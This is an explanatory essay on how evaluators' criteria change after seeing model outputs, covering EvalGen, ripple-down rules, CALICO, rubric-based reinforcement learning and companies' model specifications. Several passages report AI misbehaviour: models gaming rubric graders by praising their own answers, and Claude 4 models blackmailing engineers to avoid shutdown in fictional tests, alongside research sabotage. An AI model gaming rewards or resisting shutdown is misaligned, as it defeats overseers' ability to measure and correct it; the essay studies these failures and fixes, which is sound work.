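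A developer starts with a prompt and a set of its outputs. GPT-4 reads the prompt and suggests criteria in plain language, such as a limit on length or a certain tone. The developer edits, deletes and adds criteria, and may choose to grade a few outputs before seeing any suggestions. GPT-4 then writes several candidate checks for each criterion, some as short Python programs and others as instructions for a second language model to answer "true" or "false". While EvalGen runs the candidates on all the outputs, the developer gives individual outputs a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. EvalGen alternates between showing outputs that seem likely to be bad and outputs that don't. It judges this by how many checks an output fails and how rarely other outputs fail the same checks. At the end, EvalGen keeps the candidate for each criterion that best matches the developer's grades.

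Two quantities measure the match. A set of checks rejects an output if any check in the set fails it. Then:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{bad outputs rejected}}{\text{all bad outputs}}, \qquad \text{FFR} = \frac{\text{good outputs rejected}}{\text{all good outputs}}$$

FFR stands for false failure rate, and "good" and "bad" mean what the developer's thumbs indicated. EvalGen combines the two into one score, called alignment:

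$$\text{alignment} = \frac{2 \times \text{coverage} \times (1-\text{FFR})}{\text{coverage} + (1-\text{FFR})}$$

An output is rejected if it fails any check, so adding a check can never lower coverage or the false failure rate. A developer who adds checks to catch more bad outputs will usually reject some good ones as well.

Shankar and colleagues first tried EvalGen on 100 product descriptions, 49 of which they had graded as bad. Its four checks rejected 73% of the bad descriptions and 39% of the good ones, for an alignment of 66%. SPADE, an earlier method that chose its criteria without human help, used nine checks and rejected 49% of the bad descriptions and the same share of good ones as EvalGen, for an alignment of 54%. On 84 medical summaries, both methods had an alignment of 48%, though EvalGen used three checks and SPADE five. EvalGen used only 16 graded outputs per task, but the researchers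 supplied the criteria as well as the grades and had already read every output, advantages that most developers don't have when they begin.

### What nine practitioners changed

The user study had nine participants (P1 to P9), all with experience of building products on language models. They worked with outputs from GPT-3.5-Turbo, which had listed up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets, with a one-sentence description of each. Its prompt included an instruction not to extract hashtags. Participants had up to 40 minutes to build a set of checks they liked, thinking aloud as they worked. Seven began with criteria, nearly always ones generated by GPT-4, and two began by grading outputs. Both who graded first found it useful, and some of the others wished they had done the same. P2 thought EvalGen should require everyone to read at least 20 outputs before doing anything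 else.

Shankar and colleagues observed two kinds of drift in the same five participants. The participants wanted to add criteria when they came across a new type of bad output, and they also reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, P2 and P8 each had a criterion that the extracted entities should be proper nouns, and at first they marked an output as bad if any entity wasn't one. After seeing that the number of proper nouns varied from output to output, both wanted the criterion to require only that *most* of the entities be proper nouns.

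Much can depend on that one word. Suppose, for example, that ten outputs contain three entities each. In four outputs all three entities are proper nouns, in another four two are, and in the last two only one is. An automatic check rejects any output with an entity that is not a proper noun.

| Grader's criterion | Outputs graded good | Check's coverage | Check's FFR | Check's alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
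| All are proper nouns | 4 of 10 | 6/6 | 0/4 | 1.00 |
| Most are proper nouns | 8 of 10 | 2/2 | 4/8 | 0.67 |

Because the grader's criteria have changed, the model's success rate has doubled and a perfect check has become a mediocre one, even though the model and the check are the same as before. EvalGen's formulas take the grades as given, so they can't distinguish a change in the grader from a change in the model or the check.

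Stored grades can also hide a change in a person's criteria. P8 twice gave a thumbs-down to an output that P8 did not think was bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades. At the end, participants rated from 1 to 7 how well the checks matched their grades. The ratings ranged from 1 to 6 and averaged 3.8. Shankar and colleagues attributed the low ratings mainly to participants being unsure of their own criteria while grading.

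### Three changes that look alike

Criteria drift covers at least three different things that can happen to a grader, and they have different consequences for the grades already given.

Grading outputs may help people work out what they meant by a criterion. All nine participants had a criterion against hashtags, but they didn't all mean the same thing by it. If a tweet contained "#Nike", P5 did not want Nike extracted at all, whereas P9 wanted Nike extracted without the hash symbol. Both got the same check, which looked for the symbol in the output. It matched P9's grades but not P5's. P5 stated the criterion more exactly only after grading several outputs. If P5 had wanted this from the start and had just worded it badly, the new wording describes the same standard more accurately, and any earlier grade that conflicts with it was a mistake.

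A grader may also meet a case they had not foreseen. P7 noticed that some outputs kept a hashtag while others gave only the name in it, and had to decide whether the second kind was acceptable. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," P7 said. P7 may not have had an opinion before then. The new types of error that lead graders to add criteria are often unforeseen cases too. Earlier grades mostly don't need to change, except where the grader overlooked the same feature.

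A grader may instead lower the standard to what the model can do. This is the obvious reading of the "proper noun" case, and Shankar and colleagues describe participants as reinterpreting criteria "to better fit the LLM's behavior". When this happens, the earlier grades were correct by the standard at the time, so regrading the old outputs by the new standard makes the model look better even though it has not improved.

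The obvious reading may still be wrong. P2 and P8 might have realised that they had only ever needed "most", and that "all" was a careless first wording. The grades and the revised criterion would be the same under either explanation.

Lowering a standard isn't always an error. A developer who learns that no affordable model gets every entity right may sensibly decide to accept output that gets two out of three right. But deciding that output is worth using is different from deciding that it meets the original criterion, and a thumbs-up doesn't show which of the two the grader meant.

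### Weak model first or strong model first

To help distinguish the three, imagine a grader who could live through the same afternoon twice. In one version, they grade a batch of outputs from a weak model and then a batch from a strong one. In the other, they grade the same two batches in reverse order. After each batch in both versions, they also grade the same few test outputs.

If the grader lowers or raises the standard to suit whatever the model produces, the order should matter. Suppose outputs have a quality from 0 to 10, the weak model averages 4, the strong model averages 9, and the grader begins with a pass mark of 8. After each batch, the pass mark $\tau$ moves some fraction $a$ of the way toward that batch's average $m$:

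$$\tau_{\text{new}} = \tau + a(m - \tau)$$

With $a = 1/2$, the pass marks come out as follows.

| Order | Pass mark after first batch | Pass mark after both batches |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model first | 6 | 7.5 |
| Strong model first | 8.5 | 6.25 |

Suppose a person grades a test output of quality 7 after seeing one batch of outputs. They pass it if that batch came from the weak model and fail it if it came from the strong model. After they have seen both batches, the verdicts are reversed: they fail it if they saw the weak model first and pass it if they saw the strong model first. This happens because the latest batch counts most in this example. If first impressions counted more, the original difference would persist. Either way, the person's verdict on the same test output depends on the order of the batches, even after they have seen both.

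When criteria change because graders meet cases they didn't foresee, the pattern is different. The weak model probably makes more kinds of mistakes, so after one batch, a grader who starts with it has more faults to look for and is *stricter* about them than a grader who starts with the strong model. Once both have seen all the outputs, their lists of faults should match. If graders were only discovering what they had meant all along, their criteria should also agree by the end, even if they took different routes to them.

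The prediction for people who are finding out what they meant assumes that they meant something definite. P7 may have had no settled view about "Nike" and "#Nike". P7 might accept the case after first seeing it in an otherwise excellent output, or reject it after first seeing it in a sloppy one, and either decision could become a lasting rule. The two orders would then produce different final criteria even though nobody had lowered a standard. This effect can still be distinguished from a shifted pass mark, because it should appear only in outputs that raise the question about hashtags, while a shifted pass mark should affect borderline outputs of every kind.

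A grader can't repeat a session as if for the first time, but a researcher could randomly assign many graders to the two orders and compare the groups. Everyone in the EvalGen study saw outputs from GPT-3.5-Turbo, so the study can show that people's criteria changed after they saw outputs, but not how much the changes would have differed with another model.

### Whether criteria can be fixed in advance

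Shankar and colleagues argue that criteria drift means nobody can completely settle the criteria until a person has judged some of the outputs. Participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they had to grade, and explain what was wrong with the bad outputs, before they could put those criteria into words. Some of the resulting criteria also seemed to depend on the particular outputs participants had seen. If so, replacing the model or editing the prompt could lead people to revise criteria that had looked finished. Methods that tune an automatic grader to a large set of expert labels would then be tuning it to criteria that may change.

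The three kinds of change give this argument different amounts of support. Unforeseen cases are a good reason to doubt that anyone can write complete criteria before seeing any outputs. But they don't show that the criteria must depend on the tested model's outputs, since a grader might have learned the same lessons from varied outputs from other models, or from a colleague's list of past failures. Graders could often notice unclear wording in the same way. The criteria depend on the tested model in a way that no preparation would remove only when people fit the standard to that model. The best evidence for this is that two people wanted to change "all" to "most".

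The study is also small, as Shankar and colleagues acknowledge. Its nine participants were experienced developers who volunteered, and they didn't have time to repeat the cycle many times. Only three reopened EvalGen to revise their criteria and checks. The study had no comparison group that spent the same 40 minutes thinking about criteria without grading. And since most participants started from GPT-4's suggestions, some of what looks like drift may have been people replacing GPT-4's wording with their own.

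Shankar and colleagues doubt that the criteria would have settled after another hour or two, because participants were adapting them to the behaviour of the outputs and not assessing quality independently. They compare graders to teachers, who often revise a marking scheme as they discover what students get wrong, and to courts, where new cases keep arriving and the criteria never fully settle. One participant's remark that people know a bad output when they see it reminded them of a US Supreme Court justice's opinion in a 1964 obscenity case. They cite the legal scholar Paul Gewirtz, who defended that sort of judgement as an honest best attempt that a judge can keep improving.

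The reply is only partly convincing. Criteria that depend on the outputs can still settle if the outputs stop changing, and participants had a fixed set of 100 tweets and one model. After they had graded enough tweets, few outputs would surprise them. The comparison with courts better fits a product in daily use, where new inputs keep coming and the developer replaces the model every few months. Even there, it mainly supports the claim about unforeseen cases, because extending the law to a new kind of dispute is different from relaxing it because people keep breaking it.

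### Evidence that criteria can settle

Later work with similar tools offers some evidence that criteria can become stable within a session. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) describes a study of Attune, a system that derives scoring criteria from the material and lets people adjust them. Participants first spot-checked scores and recorded their own wherever they disagreed. Some proposed new criteria, found that none of the inputs met them, and took this as reassurance that the system's list was complete. They removed criteria that were redundant or too specific, then treated the rest as fixed reference points for further adjustments.

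The criteria did settle in a sense, though this may be due to participants' trust as much as to the criteria themselves. Participants quickly accepted a list that the system had written for them, and people who stop questioning a list also stop changing it. Attune had drawn its criteria from the inputs at the outset, which may have covered many cases that participants would not have foreseen.

*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), an ethnographic study of a chatbot project, describes a clearer case of people finding out what they meant. Experts wrote criteria, then saw the chatbot's outputs beside ratings from a language model applying those criteria. Where they disagreed with the ratings, they tried to clarify the wording, refined the numerical scales and added guidance on context. The criteria became more descriptive, but the experts may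 have added some of the new wording to suit that particular model.

### Measuring drift in a larger sample

Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, measured how the judgement of 63 researchers at Duke University changed. In each of two rounds, typically about three weeks apart, every researcher rated seven ideas for research in their own field. Six came from a language model. The seventh, written by a human, was the same in both rounds, and nobody knew it would be repeated. Researchers scored each idea for overall quality from 0 to 10 and on eight narrower scales, such as originality and clarity, giving 7,938 ratings in total.

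The repeated idea measures how far a person's judgement moved when the idea did not. Its average score rose by 0.44 points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.12 to 1.01, so there may have been no general shift at all. Individuals varied much more than the average did. The intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of variation in scores that reflects lasting differences and not inconsistency between rounds, was 0.59, where 1 would mean perfect repetition. The standard error of one person's rating was 1.585 points. For a change between two ratings to stand out from that noise at the 95% level, it has to exceed

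$$1.96 \times \sqrt{2} \times 1.585 \approx 4.4$$

points on a ten-point scale. A researcher who gave an idea 5 in the first round and 8 in the second might have new standards, or might just have been in a better mood. "Drift" is therefore a bold word for these results, because most of what Zhang and colleagues measured could be noise.

They also looked at how much weight researchers gave each specific scale when forming an overall score, and found no significant change between rounds. They conclude that researchers' general leniency shifts while the way they weigh the scales stays stable. But their statistical model estimates one set of weights for the whole group, so if one researcher came to care more about originality and another less, the two changes would cancel out.

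These results don't contradict the EvalGen study, because participants used the same eight scales in both rounds, could not add another, and were not asked to rewrite the definitions. The design could detect a change in leniency, which is the closest of its measures to fitting a standard to the model. Zhang and colleagues mention one possible cause, which is that the AI-generated ideas changed the baseline against which people judged the human one. Researchers rated the AI ideas substantially lower, so seeing several of these ideas in the first round might have made the human idea look better in the second. However, within a round, the average score of the ideas just before the human idea had no significant effect on its rating. The study could not isolate an effect that carried over from one round to the next.

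Between the rounds, Zhang and colleagues tuned an automatic evaluator to the first-round ratings and used it to select the AI ideas for the second. The new ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the old ones, but the score for the unchanged human idea also rose, by 0.44. Subtracting each researcher's change on that idea reduces the gain to −0.16, with an interval from −0.77 to 0.45. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the gain was transient. Because the interval includes both zero and 0.29, a safer conclusion would be that the experiment doesn't show whether the tuning helped.

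They recommend including repeated items in every round of such a study, so that a change in the raters is not mistaken for an improvement in the system. They acknowledge that using only one repeated item per person makes the correction noisy. If the errors on different items are independent, four repeated items would halve the noise, and a person's average would then have to move by about 2.2 points, instead of 4.4, to count as a change of mind.

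## How written rules are revised after seeing what a model does

The EvalGen participants who wanted "most" instead of "all" could change their minds without telling anyone. Once a team writes a criterion into a codebook or a rubric, everyone who labels with it has to follow its wording, including people who never saw the output that prompted it, and anyone can compare the old version with the new one. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric partly in these terms, saying that its criteria must be explicit and that separate evaluators should be able to apply them and get the same result. But a record of the change doesn't show whether the team found a gap in the rule or settled for what the model could do.

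### Ripple-down rules

Experts revised programs' rules in response to their mistakes long before language models existed. In the 1980s, the Garvan Institute in Sydney used a program called Garvan ES1 to add clinical comments to patients' biochemistry reports. Its rules were hard to maintain. To address this, Compton and Jansen introduced a method called ripple-down rules in papers from 1988 and 1990. *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research* (Richards, 2009) explains the method with a guessing game about animals.

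The expert starts with almost no rules and watches the program handle real cases. When it gets one wrong, the expert gives the right conclusion and picks a feature that separates this case from the one that prompted the faulty rule. The program attaches the new rule to the old one as an exception. In the purest versions, nobody ever edits or deletes a rule. Three rules might look like this:

| Rule | Condition | When the program tests it | Conclusion | Case that prompted it |
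|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Croaks | First | Frog | A frog |
| 2 | Has black spots | Only if rule 1 does not apply | Leopard | A leopard |
| 3 | Has short back legs | Only if rule 1 applies | Toad | A toad that croaks and has black spots |

Before rule 3, the program classified the toad as a frog because it croaked. The expert compared the toad with the stored frog, saw that only the toad was recorded as having short back legs, and made that the exception. The program still classifies the stored frog as a frog. The expert could also have chosen black spots, which the stored frog lacked. This toad would still have been classified correctly, but the program would then have classified a spotted frog as a toad, and the expert would have needed to add another exception.

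Compton writes in *Ripple Down Rules* that the method is based on the view that experts can never explain how they reach a conclusion, and instead justify it in a particular context. If the program labels a toad as a frog, the expert might cite its short back legs as a reason to call it a toad, without meaning this as a definition of a toad. If the program had labelled it as a leopard, the expert might have mentioned the croaking instead. The program's mistake therefore helps to determine what the expert writes down, even if the expert's idea of a toad never changes.

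The evidence for this view came from maintaining Garvan ES1. According to *A formal framework to build domain knowledge ontologies for ripple-down rules-based systems*, the context in which experts were asked for a justification strongly influenced the one they gave. This finding supports recording the case along with the rule. It is weaker support for the word "never", because experts who give different reasons on different occasions may still be able to describe some of their reasoning.

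Storing the cases also protects against careless revision, because the program checks after each change that they still get the right conclusions. As Richards points out, experts must then either admit that an earlier decision was wrong or explain why the new case is different. This makes concept evolution visible, whereas an ordinary labelling tool would store two conflicting labels.

People may keep adding rules for years. Compton, Peters and Edwards, in *Experience with Ripple-Down Rules*, report that one pathology laboratory added over 16,000 rules in 29 months while its system interpreted six million cases, or roughly one new rule for every 375 cases. They take the continuing additions as evidence that the laboratory valued the system. The additions also show that its written rules were still changing, although some belonged to new sets of rules rather than correcting old ones.

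### A codebook loop with an approval step

In a ripple-down rules system, the rules are the whole program, so revising a rule also revises the learner. A codebook is separate from the model that applies it, and someone has to turn the codebook's definitions into a prompt. *CALICO* (Yuan, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets experts see and revise that prompt without writing it themselves.

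An expert uploads a codebook to CALICO, which extracts its labels, definitions and examples and writes a prompt for each attribute to be labelled, such as how intimate a message is. A language model then drafts labels for the data. The expert reads some of them and comments in ordinary language, for example that the model keeps marking complaints about work as intimate.

CALICO summarises comments into general guidance, such as a rule about when a complaint counts as intimate, instead of pasting them into the prompt. It stores the guidance with the version of the codebook it belongs to. It then displays a revised prompt with the changes marked, and saves a new version only if the expert approves the changes.

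The approval step lets the expert reject a suggested rule, but anchoring on the suggested wording may lead them to accept a rule they would not have written. The revision also changes only the prompt, so a human labeller who reads only the codebook would not learn about the rule on complaints. People and the model could then follow different rules under the same name.

Yuan and colleagues tested the part of CALICO that revises prompts automatically from labels that experts have already given. Two trained coders had each labelled about 330 messages that people sent to AI companions. An optimiser called ReflectAgent compared the model's labels with one coder's, turned the errors into general rules and added these to the prompt. On messages held back for testing, average agreement with Coder A rose from 58.5% to 71.5%, and with Coder B from 56.1% to 63.5%. The researchers did not run a user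 study, so it isn't known how well experts catch bad revisions.

The two coders had chosen the same label for intimacy only 34.8% of the time. A prompt tuned on Coder A's labels produced labels that matched Coder A's on 75.2% of test messages and Coder B's on 41.0%. The prompt tuned on Coder B's labels matched Coder B's on 71.4% and Coder A's on 51.4%. The test had only 35 messages, but the gaps are large.

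This revision fitted the prompt to one person's reading of a codebook that was supposed to give both coders the same reading. The coders' labels stayed fixed throughout, so the standard was not lowered to suit the model. Better agreement with an expert is an improvement only if the team wants that expert's reading, which the team must decide because an optimiser cannot.

### Why fixed rubrics fail as training rewards

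Developers also use rubrics to train language models on open-ended questions, where no program can check the answer. A second model, the grader, decides whether an answer meets each criterion. If $g_k$ is 1 when the answer meets criterion $k$ and 0 when it does not, and $w_k$ is the criterion's weight, the reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k g_k}{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k}$$

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu et al., 2025) gives the example of a question about how to test for carbon dioxide. The rubric's only criterion, worth 9 points, is that the answer mentions limewater turning milky. Two answers mention this, but one adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, and the other adds an irrelevant fact about solubility. Both score 9/9. The training method rewards an answer for scoring above its group's average, so it can't teach the model to prefer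 either one. If someone adds a 3-point criterion against irrelevant detail, the second answer drops to 9/12, and training begins to discourage answers like it.

A rubric that works at the start of training can fail later, because training reinforces anything that raises the score, including faults that were rare in the original model. Rezaei and colleagues cite models that learned to praise their own answers as highly relevant. This often fooled the grader, and the rubric had no criterion against it.

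A better grader doesn't necessarily help. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a model before and after rubric training on medical questions, using three leading language models as judges. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. Since the same models judged both times, the rubric is the likely source of the reversal. The experiment doesn't show which model doctors or patients would have preferred.

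### Adding criteria during training

Rezaei and colleagues' method, OnlineRubrics, revises the rubric at every training step. It starts from criteria that people wrote for each prompt. The current model and a comparison model, either the original or the one from the previous step, each produce eight answers. Another language model compares the answers in pairs, lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns these into new criteria with weights. Removing duplicates leaves about eight new criteria per prompt. The grader then scores the answers on both the old and new criteria before the model is updated.

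The mathematical case for this concerns the criteria that are missing. Suppose there is a complete list of true criteria. Let $g_U$ be the direction in which training would adjust the model if it used the whole list, $g_R$ the direction it takes with the written rubric, and $w_I$ the weights of the criteria left out. Then

$$\lVert g_U - g_R \rVert_2 \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta \rVert^2\right]}\;\lVert w_I \rVert_1$$

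The square root measures how sensitive the model's probabilities are to small changes in its parameters. For a given sensitivity, training can go less far in the wrong direction when the missing criteria carry less weight. But the result assumes that every written criterion belongs on the true list. If the comparing model produces a bad criterion, that adds an error the bound doesn't include.

The experiments used Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction-following, measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to a reference model's. Its length-controlled version corrects for judges' tendency to favor long answers.

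| Training | AlpacaEval wins | Length-controlled wins | Score on held-out human rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 28.2% | 55.4 |
| Fixed human-written rubrics | 46.4% | 28.0% | 61.0 |
| OnlineRubrics, compared with previous step | 55.0% | 30.4% | 63.2 |

The rise from 46.4% to 55.0% shrinks to 2.4 points once length is controlled, so much of it may come from longer answers. The 2.2-point gain in the last column is better evidence that the new criteria helped. People wrote those test rubrics, and OnlineRubrics did not add to them, so a change in the test cannot explain the gain.

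### Attacking a rubric before training starts

OnlineRubrics responds to faults after the model shows them. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, RubricArmor, that looks for faults in advance. A language model acting as an attacker tries to write a bad answer that meets every criterion. For a question about the capital of France, it might answer "Paris" but place the city in Asia. If the answer gets full marks and a separate judge confirms that it has a serious defect, a repair agent rewrites the rubric. The system accepts the new version only if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewing agent finds that the other valid criteria are intact. The process repeats for up to seven rounds, but stops early if several rounds in a row produce no accepted revision.

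Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on existing datasets of answer pairs in which the better answer is marked. RubricArmor's rubrics gave the better answer the higher score 77.09% of the time on average, compared with 73.97% for the best rival method and 70.11% for rubrics that a model wrote in a single attempt. Accuracy fell to 71.69% when the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing bad answers. On one group of tests, the average number of criteria grew only from 4.36 to 4.66, so most of the improvement must have come from better criteria. Models trained with these rubrics got the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons.

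These revisions respond to what a model could do, but the model being trained has no part in them, so it is harder for the rubric to drift towards that model's habits. The remaining weakness is the judge, since its errors can introduce mistaken criteria, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge.

Other systems differ in how much they hold fixed. *EvoRubrics* (2026) describes training the rubric writer and the model together, from a single base model, with each adapting to the other. The rubric writer's reward includes agreement with human preferences, which gives it one outside constraint. The similarly named *EvoRubric* (2026) also describes training the two together, but with the original rubrics, the grader and the check on new criteria held fixed.

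In *CoReflect*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) revise rubrics for testing conversational models. People draft six rubrics, then an automatic analyser looks for patterns in the models' conversations and rewrites the rubrics' definitions and scoring guidance. The names stay the same, so a 4 for "Output Structure Fit" in one round may not mean the same as a 4 in the next. To check the revised rubrics, Li and colleagues had three people and a model use them to score conversations. Agreement among the scorers would suggest that the rubrics are clear, but scorers can also agree when a rubric measures the wrong thing.

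People still make some of the decisions in all of these systems, but not always the decision to change a rule.

| System | What people decide | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| Ripple-down rules | That a conclusion is wrong, and which feature makes the exception | Checks stored cases after each change |
| CALICO's comment loop | What to criticise, and whether to approve the new wording | Turns comments into guidance |
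| OnlineRubrics | The starting rubrics and the rubrics used for testing | Adds criteria without approval |
| RubricArmor | The agents' instructions and the test for accepting a revision | Attacks, repairs and approves rubrics |
| CoReflect | The six starting rubrics | Rewrites definitions and scoring guidance |

### The documents that companies write for their models

Companies also write general rules for how a model should behave. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its document a constitution. *Claude’s Constitution* made an early case for having one by arguing that written values are easier to understand and adjust than values a model picks up from large numbers of human ratings. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its document the Model Spec and publishes the source text on GitHub, where anyone can compare versions line by line.

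The clearest revision that followed a change in model behaviour concerns OpenAI's advice that models show their work. According to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the Spec advised earlier models to write out their working on hard calculations before answering. Newer models learn to do this through reinforcement learning, without the advice. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in its *Model Release Notes* an update that removed outdated guidance for models from before the "reasoning" generation. The removed guidance probably included this advice.

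OpenAI says the usual reasons for updating its written rules include public complaints, new products, policy changes, and patterns that staff notice during testing, such as a passage that reasonable readers interpret differently. Anyone at the company can propose a change, and a group from several departments approves the final text. This process responds to model behaviour, but OpenAI's description doesn't link most changes to the behaviour that prompted them.

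Anthropic made a larger change in January 2026, when it moved from a list of principles to a document that explains why Claude should act in certain ways, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune*. Experience with trained models was part of the reason. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude's Constitution* that training Claude on even a narrow behaviour often has broad effects on its understanding of what it is. For example, they write that a model trained to always recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this doesn't help the person, might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the people it talks to. They present this as a risk, not as a failure they had seen, so the passage explains the document's new style better than it explains any particular clause.

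Anthropic involved models in writing the text. The author line includes "several Claude models", and the preface describes them as contributors. OpenAI's account of who contributes to the Model Spec mentions employees and public feedback but no models. Askell and colleagues wrote mainly for Claude, whereas OpenAI wrote the Model Spec mainly for people.

An author line doesn't show how much the models changed the draft or how independent their advice was. Anthropic has trained Claude models with written principles since 2023, so a Claude model that approves of a draft may be repeating what it learned from earlier documents. Its comments could still help identify ambiguous passages, because the next model may misread those passages in the same way.

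In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the blogger thezvi would like Anthropic to promise to consult the latest Claude Opus model and the constitution's lead author, Amanda Askell, about every change, and to announce publicly when it overrules either of them. The announcements would at least distinguish being consulted about a change from agreeing to it. Thezvi also notes that later models will probably learn about revisions anyway, because their training data will include the constitution and public discussion of it.

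### What training on the constitution changed

In tests using fictional scenarios, some Claude 4 models blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's response. The changes it reports are to the training data, not the wording of the constitution, and its experiments help to show how much a written document can affect a model's behavior.

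Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant refusing to misbehave in situations much like the tests. This reduced the average rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15% across scenarios involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. When the examples also included the assistant's reasoning about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%. The assistant behaved well in both sets of examples, so the difference came from the reasoning it gave.

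Kutasov and colleagues next tried training examples that looked much less like the tests. In these, a user describes an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice. Claude first drafts a reply, then rewrites it with the relevant section of the constitution in view. A small set of these conversations cut misbehaviour to about 1%, matching the result from a set of test-like examples 28 times as large. Without the rewriting step, the rate was 19%.

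This is the closest they came to isolating the effect of the written text, but removing the step removed both the constitution and the second draft. Rewriting each reply without the constitution would have shown how much a second draft helps by itself. Claude also decided what the constitution implied for each reply, so the training data contained a model's interpretation of the rules as well as the rules.

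In a separate experiment, the researchers trained models on documents about the constitution, together with stories about AIs behaving well. Language models had written both. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The stories account for some of this drop, since adding them to the documents reduced misbehaviour by a factor of between 1.3 and 3. The benefit lasted through further reinforcement learning. However, the models still gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, so they had not fully adopted the character in the documents.

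These experiments give good evidence that training on reasons can work better than training on correct behaviour alone, which supports Anthropic's decision to explain its rules. But none of them compared two versions of the constitution, so they don't show that the 2026 text produces better behaviour than the older list would have with the same training methods.

### Improving a rule or fitting it to the model

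When training teaches a model something that conflicts with the Model Spec, OpenAI treats this as a serious bug and fixes it by changing either the behaviour or the Spec. It also tries to keep the Spec between zero and three months ahead of what its models do. This is practical, since users learn little about what to expect from a rule that no model can follow. But because OpenAI can change either the behaviour or the Spec, it can always remove a conflict by changing the Spec.

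Whether that is a problem depends on what the rule was for. The advice to show one's work was a way of getting correct answers. If newer models get them without the advice, deleting it does no harm and improves the Spec by making it shorter. But if a model kept flattering its users and the company relaxed its rule against flattery, the conflict would also disappear, and users would be worse off. OpenAI argues that published rules constrain change because any change has to be explicit. Publication lets people notice a relaxed rule and object to it, but the company doesn't have to restore it.

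A revision can also be too narrow. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on situations much like the blackmail test, it did better on the test but not on separate audits of its behaviour. A rule written for one observed failure could be too narrow in the same way, as an exception for black spots would be in the animal game. Checking whether the original failure recurs is therefore a poor test of whether the revision worked.

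The research systems above have an advantage here. Yang and colleagues checked their rubrics against existing judgements of quality, and Rezaei and colleagues used human-written rubrics that stayed the same while the training rubrics changed. But OpenAI's compliance tests come from the Model Spec. The company acknowledges that part of the improvement these tests show, a part it considers small, comes from measuring older models against newer policies.

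Scoring each model under both versions would show how large that part is. With invented figures, the results might look like this:

| | Passes under old Spec | Passes under new Spec |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 80% | 74% |
| New model | 84% | 90% |

If the new model scores 16 points higher than the old model under the new Spec, but only 4 points higher under the old Spec, most of the apparent progress depends on the choice of Spec. That progress might still be legitimate if the new rules are better and the new model learned to follow them. Checking this would require someone to read the scenarios on which the two versions of the Spec disagree and decide which version gives the better verdict, preferably without knowing how either model behaved. This works only where both versions cover the same behaviour. When OpenAI adds rules for something its older models could not do, such as acting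 as autonomous agents, the old Spec may have no verdict to compare.

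## How a trainer's rewards depend on the learner's current behaviour

A trainer who teaches by praise and punishment may praise an action one day and scold the learner for it the next, even though the trainer wants the same behaviour on both days. One reason is that people score an action partly by comparing it with what the learner usually does. This makes a change in what the trainer wants harder to detect from a list of scores than from two versions of a written rule.

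In reinforcement learning, a learner acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. Usually a program calculates the reward. Here a person gives it, by pressing a button or moving a slider. The learner's policy, $\pi(s,a)$, is the probability that it chooses action $a$ in situation $s$. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the total reward it can expect if it takes action $a$ now and follows its policy from then on. Later rewards usually count for less, because each step of delay multiplies them by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The state value $V^\pi(s)$ is the average of the action values, weighted by how often the learner chooses each action, and the advantage is the difference between the two:

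$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(s,a)\,Q^\pi(s,a), \qquad A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

An action has a positive advantage if it is better than what the learner usually does in that situation. Suppose a robot can take three actions at a doorway, with values of 0, 5 and 10. If its behaviour everywhere else stays the same, these values don't change, but the advantages still change with how often it chooses each action at the doorway.

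| Robot's habit at the doorway | State value | Advantage of worst action | Advantage of middle action | Advantage of best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst action 98% of the time, the others 1% each | 0.15 | −0.15 | +4.85 | +9.85 |
| Each action equally often | 5 | −5 | 0 | +5 |
| Best action 98% of the time, the others 1% each | 9.85 | −9.85 | −4.85 | +0.15 |

The middle action has an advantage of about +5 when the robot nearly always takes the worst action, and about −5 when it nearly always takes the best. A trainer whose feedback followed the advantage would therefore praise the middle action early in training and punish it later, once the robot had improved.

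### The virtual dog

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested whether people's feedback depends on the learner's current behaviour. They asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. After each step, the worker set a slider between −50 and 50. Its labels ranged from scolding and a mild electric shock to praise and treats, with "Do Nothing" at zero.

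The workers read that earlier training had left their dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and they saw examples of each. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog avoided them but took a longer route than necessary, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. Each dog then behaved as described for two trips and took the "alright" route on a third. MacGlashan and colleagues compared the feedback on the first step of that third trip.

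| Dog's behaviour on the first two trips | Mean feedback on the same step | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18.0 |

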